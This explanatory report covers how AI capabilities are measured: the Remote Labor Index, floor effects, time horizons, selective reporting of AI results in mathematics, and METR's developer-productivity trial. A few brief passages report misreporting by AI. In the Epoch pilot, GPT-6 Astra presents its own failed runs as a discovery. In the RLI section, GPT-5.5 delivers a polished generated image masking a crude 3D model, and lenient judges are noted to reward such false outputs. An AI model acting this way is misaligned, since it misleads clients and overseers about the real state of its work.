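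Brand and Burnham mainly criticize all three benchmarks for testing isolated tasks. The model gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in a result. It can't ask the client what they meant or show them a draft. The RLI and GDPval also supply exactly the information the job requires, whereas an office worker has to find it among old drafts and unrelated projects. APEX-Agents does include irrelevant files to imitate this, but none of the three requires knowing a company's policies or strategy. The RLI leaves out tutoring and project management because both depend on dealing with other people.

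For these reasons, Brand and Burnham think that even very high scores would not mean AI could take over whole professions. They expect people to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

These omissions make the tests easier than real jobs, but the scaffolds may have made the models look less capable than they were. In the first RLI evaluations, each model had one hour for a project and little of the software it needed. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run on the Linux computers the models used. APEX-Agents gave models 79 tools, many of them just wrappers for programming libraries that the models probably knew how to use directly.

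### The rise on the Remote Labor Index

When the RLI came out, the best system was Manus, a general-purpose agent product, with an automation rate of 2.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* then reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Overall, the best result rose from 6 completed projects out of 240 to about 38.

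Some accounts give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the judges had evaluated only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%. The leaderboard at Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* listed Fable 5 first in July 2026, with a score of 15.80%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the best achievable rate is probably higher now.

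Most of the work still fails, and some of the failed work looks finished. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it delivered, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

It is harder to say how much of the rise came from better models, because the Center for AI Safety changed the scaffold at the same time. Models now run in the coding agents Claude Code or Codex, with an added tool for operating graphical programs. They have more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. A second agent reviews each result as a demanding client would, and the first revises it until the second accepts it or the budget runs out.

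The best score grew by a factor of 6.3. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both used the new setup, and Fable 5 completed 1.9 times as many projects. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred comparisons, so most of this factor probably reflects a better model. The remaining factor of 3.3, from Manus to Opus 4.8, reflects both better models and better scaffolds. The leaderboard lists no older model in the new setup, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

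An earlier comparison shows that the scaffold can matter, but GPT-5 completed too few projects to show how much. It completed four (1.7%) when it worked through typed commands and two (0.8%) when it operated a graphical desktop.

### Floor effects

A test has a floor effect when most systems score close to zero, so it barely distinguishes between them. This is the opposite of saturation, and it can make steady improvement look like a long standstill followed by a sudden jump.

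The logistic curve shows how this happens. Suppose a model with capability *C* has a σ(*C* − *D*) chance of completing a project of difficulty *D*, as in Epoch's formula with a slope of 1. Suppose also that all 240 projects are equally difficult and that capability rises one unit at a time.

| Capability minus difficulty | Chance of success | Projects completed out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 2 |
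| −4 | 1.8% | 4 |
| −3 | 4.7% | 11 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 29 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 65 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 120 |

The first unit of improvement adds about two or three projects, a gain that random variation could hide, while the last adds 55. Near the floor, each unit multiplies the score by almost *e*, or 2.7, whatever the starting point. Steady progress on such a test therefore multiplies a very low score rapidly.

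Using the curve in reverse, to convert success rates into capability, gives a rough idea of how steady the real progress was. A success rate *p* corresponds to a capability of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the log-odds, relative to the difficulty. On this scale, capability rose by 0.53 units from Manus to Opus 4.6, 0.74 from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, and 0.73 from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. The last step added more than four times as many percentage points as the first but only about 1.4 times as much capability. The three steps total 2.0 units, enough to raise the success rate on an easier test from 50% to 88%.

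Another two units would take the best score from 15.8% to about 58%. This isn't a forecast, because some of the first two units came from one-time scaffold improvements, and the projects vary in difficulty, so the remaining ones may need abilities that current models lack.

Mazeika and colleagues anticipated the floor effect and used a second score to get around it. Judges chose which of two AI systems' attempts at the same project was closer to what the client wanted, even if both had failed. These choices gave each system an Elo rating, the kind used for chess players, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. The first systems ranged from 411 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 509 for Manus, so Manus would win about 64% of comparisons with Gemini. Newer models generally had higher ratings, although none of them completed more than 2.5% of projects.

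Because of the floor effect, the automation rate in late 2025 was only weak evidence that gains in coding were not reaching other work, though that was a reasonable reading at the time. The later rise is better evidence that models have improved at other work, but it does not show that coding practice caused the improvement, since developers also train models on simulated office work. Coding skill may also help directly, because a model can do some design work by writing code. For example, OpenSCAD, one of the programs in the new setup, builds 3D objects from a written script.

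### A broad survey of text-based work

A benchmark with scores in the middle of its range avoids the floor effect. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 judgements from experienced workers on 6,648 kinds of text-based task from the US government's catalogue of occupations. The workers rated the output of 41 models from 1 to 9, where 7 or higher meant a manager would accept it without edits.

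On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Averaged over all models, success rates ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for the written parts of installation, maintenance and repair. Since the tasks came from nearly the whole range of American occupations, improvement in the models' programming alone could not have produced the overall rise. The results fit Zhu's finding that academic and coding scores help predict scores on work-like benchmarks.

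These success rates are probably higher than the models would achieve in real jobs. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model seemed likely to save workers at least 10% of their time. The workers judged written answers to self-contained requests, and nobody had to rely on those answers afterwards. A contract clause that reads well may still fail in a dispute. But the same lenient conditions applied to older and newer models, so they distort the trend less.

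### Levels and rates in different fields

AI can be far less capable in one field than in another and still improve just as fast in both. METR's time horizons measure ability by task length, which allows comparisons between fields. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) estimates horizons from nine existing benchmarks.

The best models then had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes in software, competition mathematics and science questions, and these were doubling every two to six months. In visual computer use, where a model works by looking at a screen and clicking, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. If horizons in software and computer use both double every four months, a 50-fold gap equals 5.6 doublings, so computer use would reach any given horizon nearly two years after software did. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software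 doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months.

METR had little data for the weaker fields. Only one of its benchmarks tested computer use from screenshots. For some benchmarks, only overall scores were published, so METR had to assume that success falls with task length as quickly as it does in software. It also pointed out that none of the benchmarks covered the main skills of managers or nurses, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States.

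AI models have continued to get better at using computers. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of one of those benchmarks, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores can't be converted into a horizon comparable with the 2025 one, so they don't show whether the two-year lag has changed.

For software, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update, left the long-run doubling time at 196 days. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a faster trend since 2023, with a doubling time of 131 days. *Think Fast* (2026) found a doubling time of 373 days across a wider range of fields, with noisy signs that the rate differs between fields. But it measured what models can do without writing out their reasoning, so that restriction, rather than the wider range of fields, may explain the slower rate.

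Doubling times from different fields can also mislead for a mathematical reason. Let β be the drop in the log-odds of success each time a task gets twice as long. If a new model raises the log-odds by Δ at every length, its horizon grows by

Δ / β doublings

Raising the success rate from 60% to 70% is a Δ of 0.44. In METR's software tasks, β is about 0.6, so this improvement makes the horizon 1.7 times as long. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, task length matters much less and β is only about 0.08, so the same improvement makes the horizon about 43 times as long. This is why they could report a doubling time of 2.7 months although success rates rose by only eight to ten percentage points a year. On the RLI, longer projects are no harder for models, so β is zero or slightly negative and a horizon has no meaning. Comparing changes in success rates on fixed sets of tasks is therefore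 safer than comparing doubling times.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

The most important distinction may be between tasks a program can grade and tasks that need human judgement, and every field has both. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that a "growing chasm" separates AI's performance on the two. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research rely on tasks with easily verified answers. When they had leading agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

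The gap appears even within programming. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when people judge their software as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. One of the main researchers behind the time horizons explains in a note published by METR (2026) that developers can train a model on anything a program can grade, so automatically graded benchmarks tend to overestimate how well models do in practice.

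Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it tested models on its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but that a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, which caused 22% of its runs to return no answer. It then presented those failures as a discovery about the models it was testing.

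It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. A rejected paper shows how large the gap is at one moment, and detecting growth requires at least two measurements. Epoch's team also removed a simple chart-making task from its test once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the average score down even as they improve.

The answer also depends on the scale used to compare scores. If a coding benchmark rose from 50% to 90% while the RLI rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, the gap would widen from 47.5 to 74.2 percentage points. But the ratio of the coding score to the RLI score would fall from 20 to less than six, which looks like the RLI catching up rapidly. In log-odds, coding would gain 2.2 units and the RLI 2.0, so the gap would hardly change. The RLI consists largely of open-ended work that people judge, so its rise makes it hard to argue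 that AI isn't improving at such work. But coding could still be far ahead, by about the same margin as before.

Recent gains outside coding also leave open whether progress in coding and mathematics reaches other work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Its predecessor had scored 31.4% two months earlier, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. On a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%, and the model improved even at robot tasks it had never been explicitly trained for. In log-odds, both gains were larger than the one on FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark, where the score rose from 56.3% to 69.9%. These results are good evidence of progress beyond code, but weaker evidence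 of progress on open-ended work, because a program can probably check whether a robot has moved an object or a customer record is correct.

Developers can also train on open-ended tasks if they have a good enough judge. Yin and colleagues replaced half of the mathematics problems with chat prompts and scored everything with a reward model. This left the mathematics scores almost unchanged and produced most of the gain in conversation that came from training on chat alone.

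Such judges are not yet reliable for professional work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the RLI and adjusted it until it matched people's verdicts on earlier models. It ranked newer models almost correctly but was too lenient, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people accepted 8.3%. To catch GPT-5.5's false bathroom picture, a judge has to inspect the 3D file, which requires operating 3D software, one of the things current models do worst. Training a model against a judge like this would reward convincing but false pictures as well as good designs.

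## How selective reporting distorts what successes and failures show

The Remote Labor Index counts every project a model attempts, including the failures. Most of what people hear about AI comes without such a count. When someone tries a model on a problem, whether others hear about it depends largely on how it went. This produces a selection effect, in which the cases people see are not a fair sample of all cases. It can make a model look much stronger or weaker than it is, even if every report is true.

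Mathematics is the best-documented example, because many people have tried AI on the same public list of open problems and a few have counted the failures.

### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website that marks each one "open" or "solved".

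In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University noticed an open problem on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems that looked too easy. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he asked ChatGPT about it, and it pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used it to find lost solutions to nine more. Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder reported that Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation" and that Weil's post disappeared. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom knew of no solution. Sawhney and Sellke write in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that the label meant at least one mathematician had searched the internet for a solution without finding one.

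Two AI enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, made a similar mistake at Christmas when they posted an AI proof of Problem 333, believing that no human had solved it. Within hours, another user found a solution that Erdős had published in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. On 4 January 2026 the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof.

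Two weeks later the mathematician Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, explained why such announcements are a poor guide to how often AI succeeds. People whose model makes no progress on an open problem have little reason to report it, Tao (2026) wrote, and any reports they do make are less likely to spread. He praised a new database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven recorded failures as well as successes. The success rate was only one or two per cent, but with more than 600 problems open, that would still mean 6 to 12 solutions or more. Tao found this impressive, though nearly all the successes were among the easier problems.

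In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), a team led by Google DeepMind, give an unusually full count of an AI system's results. They ran the system on all 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open in December 2025. The system checked its own answers first, and then mathematicians reviewed those that passed.

| Stage | Problems | Share of 700 |
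|---|---|---|
| The system judged its own answer potentially correct | 212 | 30% |
| Mathematicians found the answer technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| The answer addressed the question Erdős meant to ask | 13 | 1.9% |
| The solution seemed to be new | 5 | 0.7% |

Most of the technically correct answers relied on a misprint or an unintended reading that made the problem too easy. Eight of the 13 meaningful answers were already in the literature, and by August Quanta Magazine counted nine. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, therefore warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a rate of successful proofs. Every row of the table is accurate, so someone could praise or belittle the system truthfully by quoting only the row that suited them.

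Feng and colleagues see the same one-sidedness in the common claim that AI is "accelerating science". Its supporters usually cite the cases where AI saved time. They leave out the hours experts spend checking wrong answers and searching old papers for a solution the model may have learned in training.

### How publicity changes the proportions

Suppose that AI succeeds in 1% of attempts at open problems, and that people publicise 90% of the successes but only 1% of the failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, the public would hear of 90 of the 100 successes and 99 of the 9,900 failures. Successes would make up 90 of the 189 reports, or about 48%. A reader who took the reports for a fair sample would think that AI solves nearly half of the open problems people give it.

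In general, if *p* is the true success rate, *a* the share of successes that people publicise and *b* the share of failures, then

reported successes / reported failures = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (*a* / *b*)

In the example, publicity multiplies the odds by 90. Dividing by that factor would recover the true rate, but in practice nobody knows the factor, and it surely differs between a hobbyist and a company about to launch a product.

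The number of successes is also misleading by itself because it grows with the number of attempts. Ten times as many attempts with the same model would produce about ten times as many solved problems. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), efforts to solve Erdős problems with AI grew dramatically during 2025, so part of the rise in solutions that winter came from more people trying.

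Successes are much more informative when the number of attempts is also reported. Suppose one model solves 1% of open problems and another solves 0.1%, and someone tries one of them on 700 problems. The better model is almost certain to solve at least one, but the worse model also has a 50% chance of doing so. A headline that "AI has solved an open problem" is therefore only about twice as likely if the better model was used. The full result, such as 7 solved out of 700, would be about 19,000 times as likely with the better model.

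### Easy and hard problems under one name

A success rate of 1% could mean that a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem, or that it reliably solves 1 problem in 100 and never solves the rest. Making 100 attempts at a problem would probably solve it in the first case, but would almost always fail in the second.

Erdős problems are closer to the second case. Their difficulty varies by "several orders of magnitude", according to Tao's notes on AI solutions, which The Decoder summarises in *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. Some are among the hardest questions in mathematics. Others are remarks that nobody seriously worked on, so a problem that stayed open for 50 years may not have received 50 years of effort. Tao estimated in January that one or two per cent of the open problems were simple enough for AI to solve with little human help.

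Repeated attempts suggest that a model's chance of success depends on the problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures that Bloom chose as the most interesting and difficult still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra disproved one of them in all six attempts and proved another in all four. It solved three more in some attempts but not in others. On 56 of the remaining conjectures, all 172 of its attempts failed. If every attempt had the same chance of success, about 7%, 172 straight failures would be next to impossible.

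The list is also a poor sample of mathematics. Most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) or graph theory, which have proved easier for language models than other branches. Many are isolated questions whose answers don't lead to other results. A wider review, *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), found 717 records of named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI, also highly concentrated in a few fields. Researchers probably choose fields where AI already works well, which makes its successes look more typical of mathematics than they are.

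### The unit distance conjecture and the proofs of autumn 2026

Selective reporting cannot explain all the later results. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős proposed an answer in 1946, and mathematicians generally believed it. The model found a counterexample using tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. Quanta Magazine quotes Timothy Gowers of Cambridge as saying he would have recommended such a paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

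Bloom had earlier objected to people using his list as a measure of AI progress, since many of the solved problems were obscure. He views this problem differently because researchers had written many papers on it and found partial results long before anyone tried AI on it.

In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* lists the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems, among the most important results. Later that month, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. On 20 November Levent Alpöge,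 a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that two groups of experts confirmed it the next day.

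Unreported failures can make luck look like ability only on tasks where luck can produce a success. If 100 people guess every answer on a 20-question true-or-false test, about two of them will get at least 15 right, and they will look like experts if a newspaper reports only their scores. Nobody can guess a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a successful attempt requires a system, or a person working with it, that can do the mathematics, however many failed attempts go unreported.

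Selection could still have a subtler effect, because mathematics has hundreds of famous problems and some might happen to suit AI. Anyone who looks only at the famous problems that AI has solved will then overestimate how it does on famous problems in general. This was a reasonable suspicion about the earlier results, as Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* acknowledges, but it is much weaker for the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, pointed out that people had singled out that problem for decades as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, so they chose the test before anyone knew the result. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035, so by the likelihood rule the proof should have changed their estimates a great deal.

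### How often AI succeeds, and where

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes AI breakthroughs in mathematics as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to the field. These breakthroughs do not show how often AI will make such contributions.

In August, for example, OpenAI published "a selection of ten results" on long-standing problems. Willison (2026) noted that the company said each result cost less than $2,000, but not how many other problems it had spent as much on without success. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, did say that the company had tried other major problems and failed, according to Zvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

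In its October release, OpenAI reported the number of problems it gave its model, roughly 4,000, as well as the results. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) explains that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Dividing the two numbers gives about 9%, but this is only a rough success rate because some of the results are progress on a problem rather than a solution, and the rate depends on which 4,000 problems OpenAI chose.

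The benchmark that Bloom helped build gives a cleaner figure for an earlier date. Epoch AI ran five models once on each of the 68 conjectures, with $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt, and required a Lean proof. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, at a cost of about $10,000 per solution. The other four models solved none.

GPT-6 Astra also disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős had called perhaps his first serious problem. The attempt cost $405, more than the fixed rules allowed, so Adamczewski and Bloom left the result out of the score and reported it separately. A company announcing its best results would have put it in the headline. With further attempts and larger budgets, the total rose to five conjectures, at a cost of more than $220,000.

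The 3% score probably understates the model's mathematical ability, because translating an argument into Lean can be harder than finding it. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Epoch AI concluded on 1 September that breakthroughs were "real but still fairly uncommon". Results from the next three months suggest that they have become more common, although OpenAI's later model worked on different problems and did not have to write most of its proofs within a $300 limit.

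Success in mathematics also does not show how well AI will do in other fields. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Proofs are the clearest example of work that can be checked automatically, and there is no comparable way to check whether wedding guests will enjoy themselves.

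### Which scores developers publish

Companies choose which benchmark results to announce. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra with near-perfect scores on several tests, including 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a security benchmark. The pre-release version had scored 3% on FrontierMath Erdős. The 98% and 3% scores are both accurate, and both come from tests of difficult mathematics with similar names, but a reader who saw only one of them could badly misjudge the model's mathematical ability.

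Choosing which scores to publish can even make a model look improved when it isn't. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one, and chance shifts each of its scores with a standard deviation of two points. If the developer runs 20 benchmarks and publishes the five with the largest gains, those five will show an average gain of about 2.4 points. This effect is too small to explain the largest recent changes, such as Claude's gain on that same tier of FrontierMath, but it matters more when two rival models are a point or two apart.

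### Questions chosen because models fail them

The opposite bias occurs when a benchmark's makers want it to be hard. For Humanity's Last Exam, the collection of expert questions that Valentine bet on, they tested each proposed question on several leading models and kept it only if the models did badly. The low initial scores therefore partly resulted from this selection.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. A model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each question in one half of a pool and a 10% chance in the other half, so it gets 50% right overall. The test's makers run the model once and keep only the questions it gets wrong. One tenth of those are questions from the easier half that the model happened to miss. If the same model takes the new test, it will score about 18% (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10%), far below its 50% on the original pool. If someone compares the 18%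 with the 0% it scored on the same questions during screening, the model appears to have improved even though it hasn't changed.

A filtered benchmark can still rank models and track their progress. It just can't show what share of expert questions AI can answer.

FrontierMath Erdős has a mild version of the same problem. Its conjectures all had to be open in August 2026, which excluded any that AI had already solved. Bloom roughly estimated that three to five of the excluded conjectures were of similar quality. Counting them as successes would raise GPT-6 Astra's score from 3% (2 out of 68) to between 7% and 10%, though that would credit it with the work of other systems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page for a separate set of open problems, contributors suggest questions they would like to see solved, and Epoch does not select them for being difficult for AI.

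### Striking failures

People also choose failures because they are surprising. The *AI Index 2026*, Stanford University's annual review of the field, contrasts AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad with its frequent mistakes in reading analogue clocks. The contrast shows that a model can solve olympiad problems and still fail at something a child can do. But clock reading became a well-known example because the failure is funny and easy to understand, so it can't be treated as a random sample of everyday tasks. A model that handled 99% of 10,000 such tasks correctly would still fail at 100, enough to fill a long and discouraging article.

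What counts as news depends on what people expect. People rarely report that a chatbot failed to prove a famous conjecture or that it added up a restaurant bill correctly. The earlier calculation therefore applies in reverse to easy tasks. If a model succeeds at 99% of them, and people publicise 90% of its failures and 1% of its successes, then failures make up about 48% of the reports. A reader would hear of roughly equal numbers of successes and failures on both open problems and easy tasks, although the model solves 1% of the open problems and succeeds at 99% of the easy tasks. If people reported only surprises, the reader would conclude that AI always solves the hard problems and always fails at the easy ones.

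Benchmarks with fixed questions confirm that AI abilities are uneven. But reports chosen because they are surprising make those abilities look more uneven than they are, so neither an olympiad medal nor a misread clock is a good guide to how well AI does ordinary work.

### A test that counts every attempt

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) avoided several of these problems. They asked experts in many areas of theoretical physics for difficult calculations whose answers nobody had published. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. They collected 50 problems, keeping those that AI could solve. Each agent tried each problem once with internet access and once without, and the paper reports every result.

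With internet access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of $2.33 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and two Chinese models with downloadable weights solved 27 and 21. Chance matters in a set this small, but 49 out of 50 still implies a success rate of at least about 89% on problems of this kind. There were no unreported failures that would lower that figure.

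At first GPT-6 Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes, but when Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts, they found that the original solutions to those problems were wrong and the model was right. Rechecking only the answers that disagree can introduce bias, because an error shared by the expert and the model would go unnoticed. That is unlikely to matter much here, because most of the answers were long numbers, which an expert and the model would rarely get wrong in the same way.

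A complete count does not make the tasks representative of physics. The organisers invited people they knew, and each problem needed an answer that a program could check, which is easier to provide in some areas than in others. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed its conditions, so the agents needed known techniques more than new ideas. Some contributors had used AI to help solve their problems, and those solutions may have leaked. Chandra and colleagues stress that a well-defined calculation comes late in research, after somebody has built a theory and found a question worth asking. In their experience, current agents choose problems poorly and seldom switch to a better one when they get stuck.

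The same model scored 98% on this test and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős within about two months. The scores differed because the physicists already had answers to their problems, whereas nobody who tried the Erdős conjectures had solved them. Selective reporting did not contribute to the difference.

### Judging a single report

What an anecdote about AI shows depends partly on who chose the task, when they chose it, how many attempts there were, and how much a person helped. These details differ a good deal even among the best-known results of 2026.

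| Result | Who chose the task, and when | Attempts | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | OpenAI, from problems that were already famous | Mostly undisclosed | Mostly undisclosed |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Bloom, before the test | One at each of 68 conjectures | None during an attempt |
| OpenAI's October proofs | OpenAI | About 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each | Little, according to OpenAI |
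| Riemann hypothesis | Many people, decades in advance | About six weeks of work | Alpöge directed the search |
| TheoPhysEval | Physicists, before the test | One at each of 50 problems, with and without internet | None during an attempt |

Who chose the task matters most when the same person also decides whether to report the result. A lawyer who picks ten contracts on Monday and reports on all ten on Friday gives better evidence than a colleague who remembers one impressive contract from the past year. Several colleagues comparing memories would have the same problem, as the founders in Valentine's circle did. The choice of participants can bias even a careful experiment, as METR found when some developers would not join a trial that required them to work without AI.

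The number of attempts includes those that go unreported. Someone who says that a model solved a problem "in one go" may have first tried the model on thirty other problems, or may have thirty friends who tried it and got no results worth reporting.

Human help is the hardest to establish, because Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but cannot show whether a mathematician supplied the main idea. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology therefore told Scientific American that people should not accept OpenAI's claims about single prompts until others can repeat the results with the same model (Engadget, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

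Even slight help can matter. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little headway when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they led it to believe that the problem was easier than it was. OpenAI's prompt in October told the model that it was supposed to solve the problem even if it was "open". Alpöge contributed much more. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, he steered Claude towards certain lines of attack, and Claude did more of the work over time and far surpassed him by the end. His result shows what an expert and a model can do together in six weeks, not what the model would do for someone who simply typed in the question.

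## What developers feel about coding assistants and what trials measure

A programmer who uses an AI coding assistant every day sees its failures as well as its successes, so selective reporting distorts that experience less than it distorts the news. But programmers don't normally do the same task both with and without AI, so one who fixes a bug in 50 minutes with an assistant has to guess how long it would have taken alone. METR has tested how accurate such guesses are.

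### METR's 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of well-known open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for contributions.

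1. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, each meant to take at most two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and logged the time it took, including any changes that reviewers asked for.
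5. At the end of the study, the developer estimated how much AI had changed the time the tasks took.

When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models. The tasks were fixed before the coin toss, so splitting one job into three or writing longer code with AI could not make a developer look more productive.

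The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR estimated the change in completion time,

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

and adjusted it for how long the developers had expected each task to take. The result was +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. Everyone METR asked had expected the opposite.

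| Who made the estimate | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, in advance | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, in advance | −38% |
| The developers, before each task | −24% |
| The developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The lower end of the interval is close to zero, so the trial is only moderately strong evidence that AI slowed these developers down. It is much stronger evidence that AI did not speed them up by 20%. The developers misjudged the effect by 39 percentage points, even after each had spent about 30 hours on the tasks and though the measured times came from their own logs.

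### Why the developers did not notice

The developers' forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they usually knew which tasks would take a long time. They misjudged only how AI would affect those times.

One likely reason is that this difference is small compared with the ordinary variation between tasks. METR's interval implies that a typical task took about 1.8 times as long as forecast, or was shorter by the same factor. Each developer did only about 15 tasks, so a developer whom AI slowed by 19% could have seen anything from a 36% reduction in time to a doubling, even with a perfect memory of every task. One person would need nearly 200 randomly assigned tasks to distinguish a 19% slowdown from no effect.

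AI also changes how developers spend their time. METR labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds, then analysed the 84 hours left after removing faulty or unreliable recordings. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Developers can easily notice an assistant writing 80 lines in a few seconds but have more trouble adding up the minutes lost afterwards. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the result away and did the work by hand.

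Some developers also said that AI made the work less tiring. Easier work may feel faster, though the trial did not test this. The reduced effort would also help explain why many of them kept using Cursor, since a tool that makes work easier can be worth using even if it slows the work a little.

METR checked 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it too often, and they already knew their projects extremely well. The projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the code, such as why a strange-looking line had to stay. METR found evidence against six other causes, including cheating and outdated models. It regards this analysis as speculative because 246 tasks are too few to divide into many groups.

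### How far the result generalises

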